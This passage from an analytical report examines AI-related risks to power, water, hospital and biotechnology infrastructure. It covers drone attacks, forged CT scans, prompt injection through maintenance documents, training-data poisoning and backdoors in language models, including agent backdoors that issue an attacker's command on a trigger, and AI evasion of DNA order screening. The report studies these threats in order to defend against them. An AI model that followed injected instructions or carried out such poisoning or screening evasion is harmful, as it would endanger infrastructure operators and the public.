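These abilities matter less against infrastructure than against soldiers. A substation doesn't move, and its location is on public maps, so a drone with satellite navigation can fly to it on a preset route. Many substations have no jammers, and in the United States private companies may not legally operate them. Even without AI, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, and both sides in the war in Ukraine use such drones. By the removal test, AI is not essential to an attack on an undefended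 substation. It becomes important at a site that relies on jamming, or on detecting the pilot's radio signal, because a drone that flies itself may give off no signal. Nets, walls and spare transformers protect a site whether or not the drone uses AI.

### Drone attacks and plots from 2020 to 2026

In July 2020, a small commercial drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without damaging it. US agencies later judged that someone had modified it, probably to cause a short circuit, and called it the first known case of its kind against American energy infrastructure. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee who, according to prosecutors, was preparing to fly a drone with explosives into a Nashville substation and had discussed the plan with undercover FBI employees. Neither case is publicly known to have involved AI, but both show that an individual can attempt this kind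 of attack with commercially available equipment.

States have done far more damage. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with drones since 2022, often alongside missiles. Sending hundreds of drones along preset routes requires planning and money but not AI, and public accounts seldom establish whether a particular strike on the grid used AI. TechRadar's *Ukraine warns Russia has built metal-cutting drones to topple its power grid* reports that in August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence said Russia had built a drone with an explosive charge in its wings to cut through metal and bring down power infrastructure. The reported innovation is the charge, which needs no AI, and the claim comes from one side in the war.

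The same caution applies to a Russian claim from October 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Says It Caught Ukrainian Agents Preparing Close Range Drone Attack* (2026) reports that the FSB said it had arrested two men who, on instructions from Ukraine's security service, were preparing drones to attack an electricity facility and part of Moscow's air defences. The drones were first-person-view models, which a human pilot normally steers through the camera, and nothing in the FSB's account suggests that they used AI.

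The best evidence of AI in attacks on energy sites concerns Ukraine's long-range drone strikes on Russian oil refineries. CNN reported in April 2024 that the drones carried computers with satellite and terrain data, which kept them accurate despite jamming. CNN's source was an unnamed person close to the Ukrainian drone programme, so how much the AI contributed is uncertain. But using AI for navigation makes sense, because these drones must fly hundreds of kilometres through areas where Russia jams satellite signals.

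Data centres became targets in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes cut power to equipment, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon did not report that the attackers used AI. A data centre is a large building at a known address, so a drone that can navigate by satellite to within a few metres can hit it without having to recognise it.

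## AI inside infrastructure operations as a point of attack

Power companies, waterworks and hospitals also run their own AI, and an attacker who can mislead it may not need to tamper with a pump or a breaker directly. There appears to be no well-documented case of an outsider cutting off power or water this way. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, scenarios and a trial attack in a working hospital.

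### Where operators use AI

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Some newer programmable logic controllers run small prediction models that detect abnormal readings or help keep equipment in a safe state. In control rooms, models search incoming data for early signs of a fault. Other models use months of stored readings to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models mostly run on office networks, where they work with data exported from operational technology.

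Operators can use AI to forecast demand, and some radiologists use it to help read scans. Assistants built on language models draw on manuals and repair tickets to answer staff questions.

It isn't clear how common AI is in infrastructure operations. CISA gives no adoption rates, and a general survey of business use would not show whether a water company uses AI to write letters or to schedule its pumps. The risk depends on how the company uses it. A bad pump schedule can empty a tank, which is more serious than replacing a part too early because of a bad maintenance prediction.

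### Poisoning a model and falsifying data

Suppose the model that sets the small utility's pump schedule was trained on three years of records to predict how much water the town uses at each temperature. On hot afternoons the town uses 80 cubic metres an hour. An attacker changes the old records to show 50, and the utility retrains the model on them. On the next hot afternoon, the pump supplies 30 cubic metres an hour too little. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, so its water level drops by 0.3 metres an hour. At that rate, a tank holding three metres of water is empty in ten hours.

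The attacker could get the same result without altering the records by sending the model a false temperature on the day. The model would then work correctly on a wrong input. The attacker could also change the tank level on the operator's screen so that the operator thinks the tank is full and turns off the pump, which would work just as well at a utility without AI.

People use "data poisoning" loosely for all three attacks, but only the first poisons the model, and each needs a different repair. Retraining a poisoned model on the same records would reproduce the fault, so the utility has to find the altered records or go back to an older copy. A model given a false temperature works again as soon as the reading is corrected, while a false screen can't be fixed by changing the model.

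### The 2019 hospital scan study

In the best-known experiment on tampering with medical scans, AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents software that falsifies the CT scans doctors read by adding or removing lung tumours. The software redraws a small block of the image to match the tissue around it.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that some had been tampered with. Thirty scans had a tumour added, 30 had their real tumours removed and 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of the scans with tumours removed, although the paper's summary figures for removals are 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. They made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans,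 so poor skill doesn't explain the result.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still fooled them 70% of the time and removals 90%, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 60% and 87%). These rates are rough because there were only five scans of each kind, but the warning helped much less with removals. Removals are probably also the more dangerous attack, because a patient whose tumour has been erased from the scan may go home, whereas the radiologists said that every patient with an added tumour needed follow-up, and a biopsy could expose the fake.

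The study also offers some evidence that the forgery depended on AI. When the researchers used simpler software that pasted in pictures of real tumours, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

In a penetration test to find out whether an attacker could reach real scans, researchers secretly connected a device to a CT scanner's network in a working hospital. They could intercept and alter scans because the network did not encrypt them. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers encryption was "not common practice".

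Later work suggests that forgery is getting easier. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add lesions to real scans or remove them. *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) describes a test, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, of whether 17 radiologists from six countries could spot entirely synthetic X-rays. Only seven noticed the fakes before the researchers mentioned them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Once warned, the radiologists told real from fake with 74.8% accuracy on one set of images and 70% on the other. More experienced radiologists did no better, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. This test is less relevant to patient safety than the 2019 study, because an invented X-ray is more useful for insurance fraud than for changing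 a particular patient's diagnosis.

Software can also look for forgeries, but forgers keep getting new tools, so *HexMIL* (2026) trains a detector on CT scans altered by one kind of generator and tests it on scans altered by others. A digital signature can expose even a realistic forgery, because any change made after the scanner signs an image breaks the signature. The standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital's imaging system use them. In 2026, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) still described signing images at the moment of capture as a proposal. A signature would not help if the attacker controlled the scanner.

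### Prompt injection, suppliers and unapproved tools

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material, and the model follows them. For example, a maintenance bulletin could contain a line instructing any AI assistant to describe a certain pressure alarm as harmless. If the assistant only answers questions, the attack depends on someone believing the answer. If it is an agent that can close alarms or issue work orders, it may act on the hidden instruction directly.

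A filter that detects hidden instructions will not catch a false fact in a document. If the bulletin gives the wrong pressure limit, the assistant will repeat it while still following its instructions.

The attacker may also reach the operator through a supplier. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A corrupted update to such a device would arrive through a channel the operator trusts, and could also reach the supplier's other customers. Operators can demand a list of the AI components in a product and check that each update carries the supplier's signature. But as Thapa and colleagues point out, these checks verify where a component came from but not whether it behaves safely.

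Employees can create a weakness without any attacker. For example, an engineer repairing a pump might paste its wiring diagram and alarm log into a public chatbot. The utility then no longer controls who has the diagram, which stays useful to attackers for years, and it has no record of the chatbot's advice. A ban alone may only lead staff to hide the practice, so Thapa and colleagues recommend giving them an approved tool that keeps logs and limits access.

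### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't include the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors, which enter during training, from prompt injection, which requires the attacker to deliver instructions while the model is in use. Deleting a bad document, which ends a prompt injection, does not remove a backdoor from the model.

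Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, so anyone who publishes a page has some chance of influencing them. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

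The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (short pieces of text), or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training tokens, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

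The experiment is far from an attack on infrastructure. The backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little damage. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and extra training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

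Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled one of these gaps. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents. The backdoor survived and made the agents issue a command the attacker had chosen. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for about 93% of test requests containing the more effective of two triggers. It almost never did so without the trigger, and it scored normally on ability tests.

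That result took about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text, far more than 250. In a single comparison using the less effective trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. The figure of 250 therefore should not be applied to agents that operate equipment. However, the attack worked better on larger models, and the largest one tested was small by commercial standards.

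These findings apply to language models, such as those used as assistants or to sort security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies alerts. At a utility, such errors could hide an intruder. The findings have little bearing on a model that forecasts water demand from the utility's own records, because an attacker would first have to get into those records.

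Filtering can remove most poisoned data before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a learned backdoor from a model already in use. Hu and colleagues therefore focus more on limiting what the agent can do, by giving it few permissions, screening its commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones.

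### From a false document to an unsafe switching order

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company that runs high-voltage lines uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. The assistant draws on manuals, old tickets, notes about the grid's layout and suppliers' advisories. An attacker corrupts one of these sources. During a stressful incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it.

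In a hypothetical case, lines A and B each carry 400 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can safely carry 600 MW. The attacker edits a note so that line B's limit reads 900 MW. When an alarm sounds on line A, the operator asks whether it is safe to disconnect the line for inspection. The assistant answers that line B can take the full 800 MW. Once the operator disconnects line A, line B carries a third more than its real limit, so its protective relay soon disconnects it and the city loses both lines.

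| Stage | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The attacker changes line B's limit | Signed documents, and a second person who approves every change |
| Search | The assistant finds the false note | An automatic comparison with other records, which still show 600 MW |
| Advice | The assistant recommends disconnecting line A | A rule that sends switching questions to an engineer |
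| Decision | The operator accepts the advice | A link to the source, and a colleague who checks the limit elsewhere |
| Switching | The operator disconnects line A | Separate software that calculates the new flows and blocks the order |
| Aftermath | Line B disconnects, and other tools reuse the false note | Staff who withdraw the note, stop using the assistant and follow manual procedures |

Five checks could catch the error before line A is taken out of service. If each check missed it one time in five, and the checks were independent, all five would miss it once in 3,125 times. But they may not be independent. If the colleague and the flow software both take line B's limit from the corrupted library, they will approve the order too. The best protection in this example is a flow calculation that uses limits stored where the attacker has not reached.

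Human review is probably the weakest check, even though it is the one people tend to rely on. An operator who has followed a hundred good recommendations has little reason to doubt the next one, and little time to check it in an emergency. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should judge protections by how quickly they contain unsafe behaviour after it first occurs, rather than by detection accuracy alone. By that standard, an accurate warning fails if it arrives after line B has disconnected.

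AI isn't strictly essential here under the removal test, since an operator who read the false note directly could make the same mistake. The assistant makes the mistake more likely because it finds the note within seconds and presents the number in a confident answer. The operator may never see the note or notice that somebody edited it last week.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in OT

CISA and its partner agencies give their firmest advice about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can invent plausible but false information, and their reasoning is hard to audit. The agencies are more open to prediction models, but want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment.

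The agencies also recommend sending data out of OT to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. Then an attacker who took over the grid company's assistant couldn't use it to open a breaker. The false advice about line B would still get through, so owners need other protections too. They are advised to set safe limits for the AI's output and to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the output exceeds them. Staff should keep practising manual operation and check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate gauge or the sound of a machine.

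Owners should test AI away from live equipment and log its actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's. They should demand that suppliers disclose what AI a product contains and where it runs, and ask for a way to switch the AI off.

The agencies also ask owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a detector checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, or about 88 times a year. If the pump has two real faults a year and the detector catches both, only one alarm in 45 is real. Staff will soon learn to ignore the detector, and an attacker could speed this up by causing more false alarms before attacking.

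The guidance is voluntary, and parts of it assume a large organisation. It calls for senior leaders, cybersecurity teams and specialists in OT, IT and AI to oversee the system together, but the small utility has three workers. The most useful advice there may be to check whether an established tool would be enough before buying AI. A float switch has no training data for an attacker to poison, and although it can't forecast demand, it will keep the tank from running dry on a hot afternoon.

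## AI and biotechnology in health, food and water systems

A float switch can keep a small utility's tank from running dry, but staff have to send samples to a laboratory to find out whether the water is safe to drink. In the United States, a system serving 4,000 people has to test at least four samples a month for bacteria. The laboratory keeps the results on a computer, so an intruder who changed a result could hide contamination or cause a false alarm without going near the well.

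Hospitals, drug makers and food companies also depend on both living material and computers. In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Murch, So and colleagues (2018) proposed a new discipline of that name to protect biological research, production and data against digital attack, and to protect the links between digital and biological systems. They called their own, longer definition a first attempt and expected it to change. They wanted a separate field because biosecurity specialists and computer security specialists generally didn't know each other's work. Biosecurity specialists mostly worked on the misuse or accidental release of dangerous organisms.

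### The loop from data to living cells

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing machines read DNA into a computer file, and synthesis machines build DNA from one.

Suppose a company wants a better enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, for treating waste water. It finds a known enzyme in a sequence database and uses design software to generate possible changes to the gene. It then orders the new DNA online from a synthesis firm. Laboratory robots put the DNA into microbes and measure how well the enzyme works. Those measurements go back into the design software, and the cycle repeats. Once a version works well enough, a production plant grows the microbes in large tanks, where controllers regulate temperature and acidity much as the utility's PLC regulates the water level.

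An attacker could interfere at any stage. The consequences below are scenarios.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Possible consequence | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | Records in a database | The software works from false information | Comparison with an independent copy |
| Design software | The suggested sequence | The product fails or does harm | Review by a biologist |
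| DNA order | The sequence sent to the supplier | The wrong DNA arrives | Sequencing the DNA on arrival |
| Automated laboratory | Robot instructions or measurements | Wasted work or misplaced confidence | Repeating key experiments elsewhere |
| Production plant | Temperature and other settings | A ruined batch and perhaps a shortage | Separate gauges and a test of each batch |

The health sector depends on this loop most, for vaccines, insulin, many cancer drugs and diagnostic tests. Food and agriculture use it for seeds, animal vaccines and contamination tests. Sewage works rely on microbes to break down waste, though most of those microbes occur there naturally. Chemical companies use engineered microbes to make enzymes and fuels.

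The bioeconomy's share of the US economy is hard to determine. Murch and colleagues valued the American bioeconomy at $4 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of the country's output. In 2020, the US National Academies put it at about 5%. The gap probably reflects differences in what each estimate counts more than any change in the economy.

### Malicious DNA and altered DNA orders

In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington showed that DNA could be used to attack a computer that analyzes it. They translated a short piece of malicious code into a DNA sequence, ordered the DNA and ran it through a sequencing machine. When a program processed the resulting file, the code took control of the computer.

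The researchers had deliberately weakened that program, so the experiment showed only that such an attack is possible. They also looked at real programs for handling DNA data and found many with poor security. There is still no publicly known case of a criminal using DNA this way, which makes sense because emailing a laboratory's staff is an easier way into its network. Laboratories can defend against such an attack by treating files from sequencing machines with the same suspicion as files from strangers.

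A 2020 study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel described how malicious software could change a biologist's DNA order before it reached the supplier. The attacker would not need a laboratory. The researchers tested part of the attack, without making anything dangerous, and found that screening based on the US guidance of the time missed 16 of 50 disguised sequences. Suppliers could defeat the basic attack by confirming each order through a separate channel, and customers could do so by sequencing the DNA they receive.

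Both attacks are cases of convergence that don't need AI, though AI could help a biologist who can't write malicious software.

### Attacks on drug makers and hospital suppliers

Murch and colleagues report what they call the first systems analysis of a biomanufacturing plant, a facility that made protein-based drugs in quantities large enough for clinical trials. They examined production, the supply chain, the building, and the information systems and their links to equipment. They didn't attack or alter anything, so they identified possible weaknesses but didn't test whether an intruder could exploit them. The published version gives only general findings. Exploiting some of the weaknesses would require physical access, which network monitoring would miss. The team thought fairly simple measures would often reduce the risk considerably.

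The known harm has come from cruder attacks. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck. The attack required no knowledge of how vaccines are made, but Merck had to halt some production and later borrowed doses of one of its vaccines from a US government stockpile to cover the shortfall. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, which had apparently been aiming at Ukraine.

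In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and encrypted its systems. The hospitals could no longer match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied more on type O blood, which is safe for most people, and the health service appealed for donors. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, one of the affected hospital trusts said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the attack.

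A more careful attacker might target the product. Suppose a plant uses living cells to make a drug, producing 25 batches a year that take 14 days each, and an intruder makes a temperature sensor read two degrees too low. The controller adds heat until the cells die, and the plant loses one batch, or 4% of its annual output. With a month of stock in the warehouse, the plant could probably still supply patients. A subtler change could leave the cells alive but make the drug slightly defective. The plant's tests should catch the defect before the drug is sold, unless the intruder can also alter the test results. That risk is a good reason to keep the testing laboratory on a separate network from production.

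### Laboratories that people or AI can run from a distance

Cloud laboratories, whose robots customers direct over the internet, existed well before today's AI agents, but AI can now write the robots' instructions and interpret the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes BioMARS, a system in which AI models write a procedure, translate it into commands for a two-armed robot and check for mistakes. BioMARS grew cells about as well as people did by hand.

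*ABC-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI agents do tasks that require both biology and software skills. Leading models matched or beat the human experts, although only a few experts took part. Chan and colleagues report that in three laboratory checks, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. That model dates from 2025 and is far less capable than current models.

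AI can also revise an experiment based on its outcome. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested this with GPT-5, which proposed changes to laboratory work, analysed the results and tried again. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on physical experiments. An automated laboratory can run those experiments with less delay.

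Laboratory automation may also remove part of the safeguard provided by the need for hands-on skill. A person who can't keep cells alive could pay to use a robot that does it, with a language model writing the robot's instructions. Under the removal test, neither the model nor the robot would be enough alone. But someone still has to stock the machines and clear jams, and Chan and colleagues say that automated laboratories only partly close the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning.

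A cloud laboratory can also be safer than a private one for work that uses risky knowledge, because its operators know who their customers are, choose which materials to stock and record every instruction. Someone working in a rented garage faces none of those checks. The advantage disappears if a criminal can use a stolen customer account, or if an intruder can change the robot's instructions after staff have approved them. Murch and colleagues cite a warning about such weaknesses by Eleonore Pauwels, who studies how emerging technologies combine. Owners could have a person approve unusual requests and keep that approval on a system the customer's AI agent can't reach.

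### AI protein design

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Many medicines work because a protein binds to a particular target in the body. Designing a new protein used to require specialists and specialised software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, suggests that general-purpose models can now design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Of 322 designs tested in a laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each target. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

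The models did better in a second round, where the tasks were less demanding. They redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to those targets. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) could still bind.

RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design tool from 2023, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. This figure isn't directly comparable with other results because the targets differed, and some are much harder than others. On a computer test that used the same tasks for each system, RFdiffusion scored 27.8%, GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower, and a newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7%. A good score on this test doesn't guarantee that the protein works in a test tube.

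GPT-6.2 did not open a new route under the removal test, because people could already design binding proteins with other tools, but it may reduce the skill needed to use the existing route. Binding alone would also not make an organism dangerous, since the organism would have to survive, reproduce and spread. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. However, AI has designed complete, working viruses that infect bacteria, so it is getting closer to that capability.

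Many biological design tools are open to anyone. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the best in detail. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Developers sometimes leave sensitive data out of a model's training, but outside researchers partly restored one model's missing ability by training it further. Checks at the point where a design becomes physical DNA are therefore especially important for open tools.

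### The test and repair of DNA screening

Many DNA suppliers use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, and software that looks for similarity may then miss the DNA that encodes it. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested how well screening software detects these redesigned proteins.

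Researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, entirely on computers. Screening software did not consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers helped the software's makers repair it before publishing. Four commercial DNA suppliers took part in the work, according to the page on *The Paraphrase Project*. The trade site GlobalSpec reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

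The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the variants would have worked, and some of the 3% that the tools still missed may be harmless. Suppliers also have protection beyond the software, because a person who keeps trying will attract attention if one flagged order prompts staff to call the customer and check earlier orders. The software offers no protection when a supplier doesn't use it, or when a customer uses a benchtop DNA printer without built-in screening. Governments decide whether suppliers must screen orders.

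*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, June 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired tools. Two performed well without further changes and exceeded the US screening framework's standards. The other two improved in new versions. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked on the original study, so he was testing a repair he had helped make. He still concludes that suppliers urgently need methods that don't depend on sequences alone.

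Screening for dangerous new proteins would have to predict what a protein does. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' reactions to research, called such prediction a significant future challenge. Until it is solved, screening will need regular updates, as antivirus software does. Those updates will have to keep pace with AI agents, which already do better than the median human expert on a test of evading screening, according to Chan and colleagues.

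### Trials of AI help for novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could carry out laboratory work with the help of such a model.

Two trials tested this with AI models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets with expert results.

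AI models working alone often did even better, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could have. Almost 90% reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. One weakness of the design is that the researchers randomly assigned only the 47 people with technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Another is that everyone knew which condition they were in.

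The second trial took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked four hours a day on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one used in gene therapy. They received training only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI.

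Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help with growing cells, which 68.8% of participants managed with it and 55.3% without it, though chance could also explain that gap. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

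Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. However, the main result can't show that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

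The models gave good step-by-step instructions, but when the work involved choosing DNA fragments, they often gave answers that a beginner couldn't tell were wrong. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

An industry group representing AI companies helped fund the trial. The group was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

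Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. AISI tested the plans' feasibility in a laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's internal studies also found that novices using AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but those successes alone don't show that AI improved their performance.

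Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model, Beam, or an older Chinese model, Kimi K3. Beam gave less help. The comparison helps in judging whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models already available, but it doesn't measure how much more either model helps than an internet search alone.

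| Trial | People | AI models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cited by Chan and colleagues | 100 | GPT-4 | Written answers | At most a slight gain, possibly chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection | Small group of novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | Written plans | Beam helped less than Kimi K3 |

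All the models in the two larger trials are now more than a year old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a model released in June 2026 scored higher than every earlier one on three of four biology knowledge tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The summer 2025 result can't be treated as an upper limit on how much AI helps a novice in December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it that way.

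### How much AI adds to the danger

The case for large uplift rests on the speed of that progress and on the skills that Hong and colleagues' participants picked up without a teacher. Biologists had long thought that growing cells required tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis with the stronger claim that such barriers are overstated, because current models can guide a user accurately through difficult laboratory work. If that is right, better models and a camera over the bench could close much of the remaining gap.

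The case against starts with the trial's narrow scope. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Even so, more than nine in ten participants failed. A real attacker would also have to get the materials without being noticed, produce enough of the organism, keep it alive and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. It killed people with a chemical weapon instead. Its failure suggests that a sound plan isn't enough, though a single case from thirty years ago is weak evidence about future groups.

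Help with planning can be harmful even if laboratory work is the main barrier. Suppose one person in five can plan a project and, independently, one in fifty can carry it out. Then 0.4% can do both. If AI raises the share who can plan to four in five, 1.6% can do both, although the laboratory work is as hard as before. But if everyone with the laboratory skill could already plan, better planning would not increase the number who can do both.

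Much therefore depends on whether people with practical laboratory skills lack the relevant knowledge. Trained biologists mostly have it, at least in their own field. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology, or experts from a neighbouring field, to gain more than complete beginners because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The large trials tested novices. This is a serious gap because someone who already has a laboratory, a salary and a reason for ordering materials may be closer to doing harm than any of the 153 people in the trial.

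An organised group could divide the work among its members and use AI for the parts they could not do themselves. An insider might need little technical help and could get past the checks on customers and materials. Governments already have experts, so AI may add proportionately less to their programmes, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to the work of a lone amateur.

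In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is considered opinion, and forecasters in the same report changed their views after seeing the trial's results. The 1.4-fold estimate from 2025 is well short of fivefold. The evidence supports a real and growing benefit for planning and computer work, but support for a large benefit in laboratory work is much weaker. Repeating the trial with current models and some experienced participants would be more informative than another knowledge test.

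### How a biological event harms infrastructure

An outbreak harms essential services through its effects on the people who use and run them, while leaving pumps and power lines intact. It can result from an attack, a laboratory accident or natural causes.

An outbreak strains hospitals first. The number of occupied beds is roughly the number of patients admitted each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay. A hospital with 20 intensive-care beds that admits two patients a day for seven days each fills 14 of them. If an outbreak adds one patient a day, and those patients stay for 14 days each, the hospital needs another 14 beds and is eight short. A 50% rise in admissions has doubled the need for beds. Patients with heart attacks and injuries need the same beds, so the outbreak also harms people who never caught the disease.

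The utility's staff can fall ill too. If each of its three workers had a one-in-five chance of being off sick in the worst week, and the chances were independent, the chance of all three being off together would be less than 1%. But they share a truck and a small office, so one case makes the next more likely. A contractor who might replace them could also be ill that week. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live at work to keep them from catching Covid-19. A waterworks with three employees can't easily do that, but it could train a retired worker or a neighbouring town's operator in advance.

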